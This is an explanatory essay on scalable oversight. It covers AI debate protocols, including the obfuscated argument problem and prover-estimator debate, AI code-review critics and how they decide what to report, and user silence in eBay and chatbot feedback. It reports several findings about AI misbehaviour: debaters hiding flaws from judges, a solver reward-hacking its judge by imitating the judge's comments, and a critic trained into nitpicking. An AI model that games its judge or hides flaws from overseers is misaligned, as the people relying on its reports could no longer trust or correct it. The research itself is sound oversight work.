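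Debaters do report small flaws if any proven error loses the debate. B can win by pointing out a wrong page number, which the judge can confirm at a glance, instead of spending perhaps all three turns explaining the weight of the road surface. But B also wins if the bridge is strong and the page number is A's only mistake, and then the judge ends up with the wrong answer. If each statement has a 2 percent chance of containing a slip, a debater with the right answer loses about a third of its debates when it makes 20 statements and about a tenth when it makes five, so honest debaters would learn to explain less.

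The 2018 proposal leans towards this rule in one respect. It lets a debater win by refuting one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, because otherwise a short debate couldn't replace a long one. For conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence, it suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. If a model called its safety factor a rough guess, for example, an opponent couldn't attack the factor for being rough.

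### The rules that Barnes and Christiano tried

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI describe testing debate with people in every role, using physics puzzles that confuse most non-experts. They began with free-form arguments. Dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, and judges struggled to track which objections had been answered. Judges who weighed the overall case therefore let through serious flaws as well as small ones.

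The team then had the debaters choose one disputed claim per round and argue only about that, until they reached a claim narrow enough for the judge to settle. Judges were to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and they could accept any claim on which both debaters agreed. A debater caught lying or misleading would lose. This is close to the rule that any proven error loses, although an honest slip isn't a lie. A later change, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020), offered more protection against nitpicking. Debaters now argue about which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true, so an answer with a misprint can still be the better one.

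Dishonest debaters could keep returning to the same question, so the debate might never reach a claim that the judge understood. To discourage this, a rule called "recursion payments" requires a debater to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the next round will examine. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends.

Another change dealt with probabilities. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98 percent likely, and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters with the logarithmic rule of the prediction market described earlier. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 less when it is false, so the honest debater scores 0.086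 more on average.

As in that market, small disagreements earn very little. If the dishonest debater says 97 percent instead of 99.99 percent, the honest debater's average advantage shrinks to 0.002. A recursion payment of 0.01 would be five times that advantage, so the honest debater would not challenge the 97 percent claim.

A difference of a few percentage points in the probability of each claim can decide a debate. For one physics puzzle, Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of an honest argument and already had about 30 claims. On the narrowest claims, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was roughly 100 percent or 96 percent likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A conclusion that needs 30 independent steps is 74 percent likely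 if each step is 99 percent likely, but only 29 percent likely if each step is 96 percent likely.

A dishonest debater can also spread an error out until each piece of it is too small to find. Suppose both debaters know that a long list contains 1,000 items of some kind but can only estimate the counts for parts of it. The dishonest debater claims 1,008. As the debate moves to smaller parts of the list, they give a count about 4 too high for each half, then 2 too high for each quarter, then 1 too high for each eighth. The honest debater has to guess which part to challenge each time. By the time the part is small enough to count exactly, the claim about it is probably true.

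The opposite tactic is to hide a single fatal flaw where neither debater can find it. Suppose a test shows that a very large number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can only say that each has some chance of being wrong. Honest debaters say much the same about long arguments that are correct, so the judge can't tell a flawed argument from a correct one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

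### Protocols that tolerate small errors on purpose

Later proposals accept that some errors will stay hidden and try to limit the harm they do. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, another of the original three, suggested a rule for human judges who are sometimes wrong in ways nobody can predict. One model, Alice, argues for a statement and another, Bob, argues against it. Bob may mark in advance some kinds of question, making up at most a fraction ε of all questions, and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both models had unlimited computing power, Alice would win exactly when her argument survived every change Bob could make.

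For example, suppose ε is 1 percent and Alice's conclusion depends on the majority answer to 1,000 equally common yes-or-no questions. Bob can therefore change 10 of the judge's answers. If the answers favour Alice by 520 to 480, he can reduce her lead to 510 to 490, but she still wins. If they favour her by 505 to 495, he can reverse the result. When every step of an argument must hold, Bob can defeat it by changing one answer. The rule makes small errors by the judge harmless, but it also causes Alice to lose some arguments that are correct.

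The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with the judge's. One reply was that teams of experts with more time could check some of the answers. Another was to raise ε until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. The second method bases the tolerance on how much error the system can withstand, so it doesn't show that judges err that rarely.

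The fraction also depends on which questions people count. A judge might be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions people normally ask, but the debaters might have learned to ask mostly strange questions from that 1 percent. Narrow questions are also a problem, because the answers that bear on one may be such a tiny share of the total that Bob can replace them all.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hidden flaw by giving the second debater an easier job. One model, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the false one. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. If the estimator's probabilities for the new claims are inconsistent with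 its earlier estimate, the prover earns a reward proportional to the gap, or loses the same amount if it named the wrong direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. Because small discrepancies bring little reward, the prover gains very little from a flaw it can't locate, which protects the judge in this case.

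The same low reward could mean that an estimator is penalized only slightly for many small errors that together change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. Here ε now stands for the largest chance that any one of the smaller answers is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors coincide.

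One example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would remove the majority. In the worst case, a one-in-four chance of error in each favourable study makes the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step gives the conclusion at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

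Stability also affects how quickly the models can learn. With three levels of claims and ρ equal to 4, training needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to produce a useful signal. An opponent who picks one of ten claims at random at each level would find a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates.

A prover whose only arguments are unstable loses on average, even if both models have determined that it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are likely to lose this way because one wrong step can ruin them, so the researchers suggest checking those with proof software instead. A small error also made the main result incorrect in an earlier version of their own paper, which defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the co-authors later found and fixed the mistake.

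In prover-estimator debate, small errors in the estimates can go uncorrected because the prover pursues only one claim per round. The stability requirement limits how much these errors can change the conclusion.

### What the experiments measured

Debate researchers usually check whether the judge reached the right final answer. This is a sensible test of whether debate works, but it can't show what happened to objections that would have left the answer unchanged.

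In some early experiments, people debated questions about short stories. One 2022 study found no benefit from debate, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that debate did make judges more accurate. They attributed the difference partly to longer debates, which continued until the judge chose to stop, and partly to letting judges ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story at all.

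When the judge decides when to end the debate, each further objection takes more of the judge's time. A judge who stops too early, after one persuasive point, never learns what else the debaters noticed. The debaters therefore have a reason to raise their largest objection first. If a small objection was never raised, one can't tell from the verdict alone whether nobody noticed the flaw or the judge ended the debate before anyone mentioned it.

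More recent experiments use AI models in every role. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a strong model solve a problem and a second copy act as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions when the solver argued for its answer without a critic.

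For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which it rejected right answers stayed roughly the same. For the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference to the judge's overall score. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

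The critics helped catch errors serious enough to make an answer wrong. Elasky and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, and a puzzle solution only if it matched the right grid exactly. If a program passed its tests but contained a misleading comment, a critic who disagreed because of the comment would have counted as mistaken. Removing the later rounds, in which the models replied to each other, made no measurable difference. One objection may have been enough to settle most verdicts, but we can't tell from the verdicts whether the later rounds brought out smaller flaws.

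Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and then held steady. Training on the true answers, the upper benchmark, reached 77.3 percent.

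The critic also learned to nitpick. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. For example, it objected that the problem hadn't specified whether the numbers were real or complex. It did this even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solver. If a solution was right and every vote went to the solver, conceding earned the critic nothing, while a quibble that won one vote earned 0.125. Rewarding the critic in proportion to the judge's belief keeps it from reporting a small flaw when it has something bigger to say or loses reward by speaking. Otherwise, it has a reason to raise a quibble, whether or not the quibble is fair.

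Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this. They acknowledge that the limits also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough detail. A word limit therefore keeps out some real corrections along with the padding, and accuracy on final answers doesn't reveal how many corrections are lost.

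Being right didn't guarantee that the critic would be believed, either. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded it for identifying which solutions were correct, and it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. In the reporting decision, *p* can therefore remain low even when the critic can identify the correct answer, which raises the threshold for speaking.

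Researchers need to know where the errors are to tell which objections were real. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of questions with long worked solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or identified its errors. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a critic found the mistake or persuaded the judge to reject a wrong solution for a bad reason.

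The collections don't show what happens to small corrections, because Recchia and colleagues chose errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong. Testing whether debaters leave out small corrections would require solutions that reach the right answer despite a known mistake. Researchers might find these in PRM800K, a collection Recchia and colleagues describe in which people labelled 800,000 individual steps of model-written mathematics solutions as correct or incorrect. Researchers could then count how often debaters mention the wrong step.

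## When should an AI critic stay silent about a minor fault?

In a two-sided debate, a model raises an objection when doing so might help it win. An AI critic that reviews code has no opponent and can write one more comment with almost no effort, but a person then has to read the comment and work out whether it is right.

The usual setting is a pull request, a proposed change to a program that other developers review before it is added to the main code. An AI reviewer comments on particular lines, and the developer changes the code, replies or ignores the comment.

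### The reader's rule

When OpenAI trained a reviewer for its coding model Codex, the team wanted each comment to be worth its reader's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the expected benefit of a comment against the work of checking it and the damage a false alarm does. Let *p* now be the chance that the comment is right, *h* the harm avoided if the reader acts on a correct comment, *r* the cost of reading and checking it, and *f* the further cost of a false alarm. The critic should post the comment only if

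p·h > r + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that checking any comment takes $4 of a developer's time and a false alarm costs another $10. A critic suspects that a change could delete customers' data. It has a 30 percent chance of being right, and the fault would do $2,000 of harm. The expected benefit of commenting is $600 and the expected cost is 4 + 0.7 × 10 = $11, so the critic should post the comment.

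The critic has also noticed a misspelt word in a note that only developers see. It is 95 percent likely to be right, and fixing the word would save $3 worth of confusion. The expected benefit is $2.85 and the expected cost is $4 + 0.05 × $10 = $4.50, so the critic should leave it out. Even if the critic were certain, reading the correction would cost $4 and fixing the word would save only $3. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

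Which faults a critic should leave unreported depends partly on how it presents its comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* that developers were most likely to resolve a comment if it included replacement code they could apply directly. If this cuts the reading cost to $1, the misspelling becomes worth reporting, because the expected benefit is $2.85 and the total cost is $1.50. Grouping repeated faults into one comment also helps. GitHub (2026) changed its AI reviewer, Copilot, to point out a poor variable name once instead of at every occurrence. If the misspelt word appears in six places, a single comment covering all six has an expected benefit of $17.10 and still costs $4.50.

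However, requiring a fix can lower *p* as well as *r*. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that language models judged correct code to be defective more often when the prompt required an explanation and a proposed correction.

### Four ways to build the cut-off

An operator who can't estimate the harm for every comment may use a simpler cut-off. The table adds a third comment to the example, about a manual that gives the wrong default for a setting.

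| Comment | Chance it is right | Harm avoided | Reader's rule | Confidence of at least 80% | High severity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss of customers' data | 30% | $2,000 | Post | Withhold | Post |
| Wrong default value in the manual | 90% | $20 | Post | Post | Withhold |
| Misspelt word in a developers' note | 95% | $3 | Withhold | Post | Withhold |

An AI critic that uses only a confidence score to decide what to report will favour minor faults. It will report a misspelling but not a possible data loss, because the misspelling is easier to be sure about.

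A severity filter removes small points however certain they are. According to Ionix's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company built a reviewer that reports nothing below high severity and nothing about naming, documentation or test coverage. It would withhold the comment about the manual, even though the reader would want that comment. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, told its model to suggest fixes only for major problems. It reports that developers then accepted each suggestion 50 percent more often, and that the share of pull requests with at least one applied suggestion rose by 11 percent. Developers may still have applied fewer corrections in total, which would be the case if the model made less than two thirds as many suggestions as before.

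When the number of comments is capped, whether the critic reports a small fault depends on what else is wrong, so the cap hides the most small errors in the worst code. A critic that may post two comments and ranks them by expected benefit will mention the manual in this example unless it finds two serious bugs in the same change.

The fourth method is to penalise false alarms during training. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for a correct comment and loses 4 for a wrong one. If *p* is the probability that a comment is correct, the critic gains on average only when *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8. Like the confidence score, this penalty still lets the critic report the misspelling. If the reward also penalises trivial comments, the critic learns to leave out small points. It may never write them down, so the penalty would prevent these comments rather than filter them out afterwards.

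### CriticGPT, bugs and nitpicks

Precision is the share of a critic's comments that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that it reports. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied the trade-off between the two with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, describe the bugs, and then compare several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict the contractors' preferences, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

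Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the inserted bug, but also more likely to contain an invented bug or a nitpick. OpenAI described nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful".

The ratings gave a critic little reason to mention a minor fault. A critique counted as comprehensive if it left out no "clear and severe issues", so omitting a minor one didn't lower its rating for comprehensiveness. Including it could lower the critique's overall rating, because contractors were told to favour critiques without nitpicks. The results also combine nitpicks with invented bugs, so they don't show how many of the unwanted comments were true.

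Training made the critic more cautious. On bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, which McAleese and colleagues attribute partly to this caution and partly to its having had less computing power in training. They then added a search step that let them choose the balance afterwards. The system produced 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

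reward score + length modifier × number of comments.

If the modifier is 0.5, for example, a critique with four comments beats the same critique with three as long as the fourth lowers the reward score by less than 0.5. The tested settings produced critiques that averaged between two and five comments.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the model's. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between comprehensiveness and these errors would be best for training other models. Finding out would have required a separate set of training data for each balance, which was too expensive to collect.

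### The reviewer that OpenAI deployed

OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its Codex reviewer in exchange for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy safety tool, however good its findings are. Users can instruct the Codex reviewer to change this balance, from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting as many as possible.

A reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run programs caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. Some of the apparent trade-off between missing problems and raising false alarms may therefore come from missing information.

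When training a code-writing model, OpenAI reverses the priority and accepts over-sensitive automated checks. No person reads each finding, so *r* is close to zero and, by the reader's rule, many more small faults are worth reporting. Over-sensitivity still has a limit, because the model may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to satisfy the checks.

### How often developers act on AI comments

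Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the Codex reviewer's comments. For pull requests that Codex itself had written, the share was 46 percent. Two larger studies from 2026 cover several companies' reviewers. Cynthia and colleagues analysed 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations that AI or human reviewers had started in 300 projects.

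| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% | not given |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% | not given |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change reaches the main code (human-written code, no further discussion) | 24.5% | 47.6% |
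| Zhong and colleagues | The main code adopts the replacement code in the comment | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The rates differ so widely partly because they are defined differently. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing anything. Adoption is a much stricter measure, because it doesn't count cases where the developer fixes the fault in another way. None of these figures measures the critic's precision, since a developer can agree with a small point and still decide not to spend time on it. An operator who treats every ignored comment as a false alarm will therefore train the critic to leave out true but minor points.

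The 2026 data give some reason to think that developers value minor findings as well as serious ones. In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 16.7 percent of AI suggestions about defects and 16.8 percent of those about clarity, style or structure. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, Copilot had the highest resolution rate, although about a fifth of its resolved comments concerned documentation and only 18 percent concerned missing or faulty functions. Codex had the lowest rate, although 89 percent of its resolved comments concerned such functions. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tools served different projects and may already have withheld their least useful comments. A suggestion about structure can also matter more than a minor defect.

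Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Developers dismissed the comment as low in value in only 11. In 112, they said the code was that way on purpose, and in 67, they said the AI was wrong. In another 114, they had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. The figure of 11 probably understates how often developers find comments too trivial, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply, and developers who think a comment isn't worth fixing may not reply to it.

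### Noise against silence

GitHub follows a policy much like OpenAI's. Its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that "silence is better than noise" and reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29 percent of its reviews.

The opposing argument appears in the instructions for a filter in Alibaba's Open Code Review tool, quoted in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026). According to the instructions, keeping a wrong comment takes a reviewer "a few seconds of attention", while removing a correct one "silently destroys a real finding", and nobody learns that it is gone. The filter is also instructed to keep comments on certain serious topics, such as memory safety. According to Kwon, however, the tool itself keeps no list, count or log of what the filter removes.

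Kwon argues that a critic's precision can rise without the critic improving. Suppose a critic drafts 100 comments and 80 are right. One filter removes 15 wrong comments and no right ones, leaving 80 right out of 85. Another removes 18 wrong comments and 48 right ones, leaving 32 right out of 34. Precision is 94 percent in both cases, but the second filter has discarded 60 percent of the right comments. The argument rests on this arithmetic more than on Kwon's experiment, which used eight test files and found no statistically significant differences between the reviewers.

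OpenAI's case for silence depends on how people react to noise. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 11 percent of developers reported scaling back AI review because of negative feedback, while 55 percent reported using project- or team-specific instructions to make it more precise. Adjusting a noisy reviewer therefore seems more common than using it less. But a developer can stop reading the comments without changing any setting. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 85 percent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment.

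This inattention can lose more than the small corrections gain. Suppose a review contains the comment about losing customers' data, worth $589 after costs, and ten small comments worth $1 each after costs. If the small comments lower the chance that the developer reads the serious one by two percentage points, they lose about $12 and gain $10. The reader's rule leaves out this loss because it is applied to each comment separately. Trębacz and colleagues don't measure the effect, though their case for silence depends on it.

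Developers may also have less attention to give. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human review comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. If people are checking less closely, each extra AI comment competes for scarcer attention, but people are also less likely to catch a small fault that the AI doesn't report.

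A false alarm can do more than waste a few seconds, because acting on it can break working code. Imbue (2026) ran its AI reviewer on 15 programming tasks whose solutions already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, six requesting more tests and two pointing to possible faults. After fixers acted on the findings, one solution no longer worked. One failure in 15 tasks is too few to give a reliable rate.

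Developers disagreed about the same risk in April 2026, in a discussion of Sashiko, a Google tool that reviews proposed changes to software. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, cited a test in which Sashiko caught about half of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and somebody later had to fix. iabervon (2026), in a reply also titled *False positive identification rate*, objected that this would be no improvement if Sashiko's other comments led developers to introduce twice as many bugs. The test is also weak evidence about small corrections, since it covered only errors that somebody later thought worth fixing.

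*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* proposes removing false alarms by running tests on both the original code and the critic's corrected version. These tests can't confirm that a misspelt code comment or a misleading name needs fixing, because neither changes what the program does. A filter that required this confirmation would exclude such corrections even when they were obviously right.

Whether to report a minor fault also depends on who reads the report. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) wrote that AI review of a recent set of changes had found six things worth fixing, including small bugs and places that needed better comments. pbonzini thought the reports were worthwhile for authors of complex changes but not yet ready for maintainers, who decide what a project accepts. An author already knows the code and can check a report quickly, so it makes sense to show the author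 small points that would waste a maintainer's time.

### Keeping a record of withheld comments

A critic can leave comments out of a review without deleting them. Ellipsis, a company that sells AI code review, passes every proposed comment to a second AI agent before posting. According to Ellipsis' *Gatekeeper*, this agent rejects comments that are wrong, speculative or about style, and merges those that describe the same defect. Every proposed comment stays on a dashboard with the agent's decision and its reason. The posted review also shows how many comments the reviewers produced and how many the agent let through.

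In the documentation's example, the agent posts two of five comments and merges a third into one of them. It rejects a warning about a missing value because the code already guards against it, and a suggestion to rename a function as a matter of style. A team can use these reasons to distinguish false alarms from small points and see how many of each the filter removes. Ellipsis advises customers to loosen the filter if it is rejecting real findings and tighten it if nitpicks are getting through.

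Logging a small correction keeps it available, but the error stays in the code until somebody reads the entry and acts on it. Reading every entry would use up the time that the filter was meant to save. A team could instead read the style rejections once a month and fix repeated faults together, which would take less time per fault.

The recorded reasons can also be wrong. Ellipsis uses the same model, Claude Opus 5, for its built-in reviewer and for the agent that judges the reviewer's comments. The earlier studies of correlated errors suggest that the two may share blind spots, so a person would need to check some of the rejections. Kwon goes further and does not mark a review as complete until the system has audited everything it dropped.

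Logging also captures only the comments that the critic drafts. If the critic is told to look only for major problems, the log will contain few minor ones, however many the code has. A team that wants to know what it loses by using a cut-off would have to let the critic draft freely and filter the comments afterwards.

Common measures of an AI reviewer's performance leave out the comments it withholds. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026) describes statistics on how often developers apply each type of suggestion, but these include only suggestions Copilot posted. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes measuring a review bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that developers incorporate, and its recall as the share of all incorporated suggestions that came from the bot. If the bot withholds a small correction and no person suggests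 it either, both figures stay the same.

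## What keeps small corrections out of crowd feedback and flagging systems?

The operator of an AI critic can log the comments the critic withholds, but no log records when a website's users notice a fault and don't report it. Researchers have to infer what those users noticed from other evidence.

### What silence hid on eBay

In the early 2000s, a buyer and seller on eBay, an online marketplace, could each leave the other one positive, neutral or negative rating after a sale, with a short comment. The recipient could read the feedback immediately. About 99 percent of the ratings were positive, yet online auctions accounted for 16 percent of the consumer fraud complaints the US Federal Trade Commission received in 2004.

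Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated how many dissatisfied traders had kept quiet. The figures below come from this draft; *Management Science* published the final version, Dellarocas and Wood (2008). The researchers studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held between April and September 2002. Buyers left ratings in 68 percent of them and sellers in 77 percent.

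Their method assumes that each trader was satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, and either reported this honestly or stayed silent. Silence is informative because every sale has two sides. If buyers and sellers had gone silent independently, neither would have left a rating in about 7 percent of the auctions, but the actual figure was 12 percent. In the simplest version of the model, they attribute the difference to sales that left both sides less inclined to report, and find the rates of satisfaction and reporting that best fit every combination of ratings and silence. But a rating can also prompt one in return, so a fuller version accounts for who rated first and how long each trader waited.

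The fuller version gives these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of reporting it, if the seller hasn't yet left a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

Of 1,000 buyers deciding before the seller has rated them, about 204 would be mildly dissatisfied, but only five would say so. About seven would be very dissatisfied, and five or six would say so. The ratings would show roughly as many serious complaints as mild ones, although mild dissatisfaction was nearly 30 times as common. Buyers' real ratings were similarly balanced, with 163 neutral and 191 negative. Half of the neutral comments were about the quality of the item, while 40 percent of the negative ones were about items that never arrived.

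The 79 percent estimate has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 52 to 97 percent, because so few buyers were very dissatisfied. The estimates also depend on honest ratings. If a slightly disappointed buyer left a positive rating out of politeness, the model would count that buyer as satisfied. And coin collectors in 2002 may not resemble other buyers.

Dellarocas and Wood found some support for the common view that buyers kept quiet because they feared a negative rating in return. Sellers who were very dissatisfied with a buyer posted negative ratings at about five times their usual rate after receiving one. Very dissatisfied buyers complained at about 2.5 times their usual rate after the seller had given them a positive rating, since the seller had then used the only rating available for that sale.

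Mildly dissatisfied buyers, by contrast, complained at little more than a third of their usual rate after a positive rating from the seller, even though the seller could no longer retaliate. Dellarocas and Wood interpret this as buyers returning a favour. Removing the threat of retaliation would therefore encourage serious complaints more than mild ones. A buyer who would feel ungrateful for mentioning a scratched coin would feel that way even if the seller couldn't retaliate.

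### What happened after eBay removed the threat

In May 2007, eBay let buyers also give sellers one to five stars for communication, shipping speed and two other aspects of a sale. It published only the averages, so a seller couldn't tell who had given a low score. But the ordinary ratings remained visible, and sellers continued to retaliate against buyers who left bad ones. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined sales of electronics. When a buyer rated first and left a negative or neutral rating, the seller gave the buyer a negative or neutral rating 37 percent of the time. When the buyer's rating was positive, the seller did so 0.04 percent of the time.

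From May 2008, eBay sellers could give buyers only positive ratings or none. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) explains that fear of retaliation had kept buyers from leaving honest feedback. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets*, quote an earlier eBay announcement that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did.

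Hui and colleagues found that the share of negative ratings fell by half after complaining became safer, although more complaints might have been expected. Low star ratings fell by 19 percent and formal disputes by 17 percent. They conclude that buyers had less to complain about. They estimate that 49 to 77 percent of the improvement came from poor sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest from sellers giving better service. Klein and colleagues also found that buyers became more satisfied, but they found no increase in sellers leaving and attribute the improvement to greater effort by sellers.

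When the people responsible for errors expect more reports, they may make fewer errors, so the number of reports can fall even if each error is more likely to be reported. An operator who counted only complaints could therefore have concluded that the change had discouraged reporting. For the same reason, we can't tell from the count how many mildly dissatisfied buyers began to speak up.

eBay also introduced new barriers in the same month. Buyers had to wait seven days before leaving a negative or neutral rating for certain established sellers, and the deadline for all ratings moved from 90 days after a sale to 60. The company pointed out that less than 5 percent of feedback arrived in the last 30 days. But Dellarocas and Wood had found that traders post unfavourable ratings later than favourable ones, so the new deadline probably excluded a larger share of complaints than of praise.

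### Who presses a chatbot's feedback buttons?

Few users press thumbs-down on a chatbot's response, even though doing so takes about a second and the chatbot can't retaliate. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed how 372 Google developers used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and left at least one rating in 2 percent of their conversations.

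Nam and colleagues also used a language model to judge the tone of what developers typed after each answer. It labeled about 7 percent of all turns negative, or some 2,500. Even if every one of the 200 ratings had been a thumbs-down on one of those answers, the developers would have used the button for only 8 percent of them. The comparison is approximate, because the model's label matched a human one for 85 percent of the turns that people had judged negative, and a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer. A developer who types "this doesn't work" has already told the assistant and may see no reason to tell its makers as well.

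Ratings this sparse can also misrepresent quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a deployed language model whose raw feedback suggested a quality of 34 percent, while an estimate that accounted for who had responded put it at 83 percent. According to the paper, people leave feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The ratings therefore made the system look worse than it was, whereas eBay's made sales look better. In both cases, people with middling experiences were the most likely to leave no feedback.

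Some users never find a way to give feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no feedback option. In others, users had to hover over an answer, press and hold it, or open a menu to see the option. Several products followed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating with a long form. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with chatbot users. Inexperienced users often abandoned an unsatisfactory conversation, and one explained, "I didn't know it [Feedback] was possible". Others corrected the chatbot just enough to get on with their task.

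Users also weigh the chance that a report will make a difference. Frik and colleagues worked with eBay to test a new feedback form on 13 of its customers. Some doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. Participants were more confident that a report would reach the right people when the form offered a few preset reasons and a box for details. They used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate whether an answer was helpful. For a potentially harmful answer or a technical fault, some passed over the buttons and searched the menus for another way to report it. These tests can identify obstacles but can't measure how many reports each one prevents, and the participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70.

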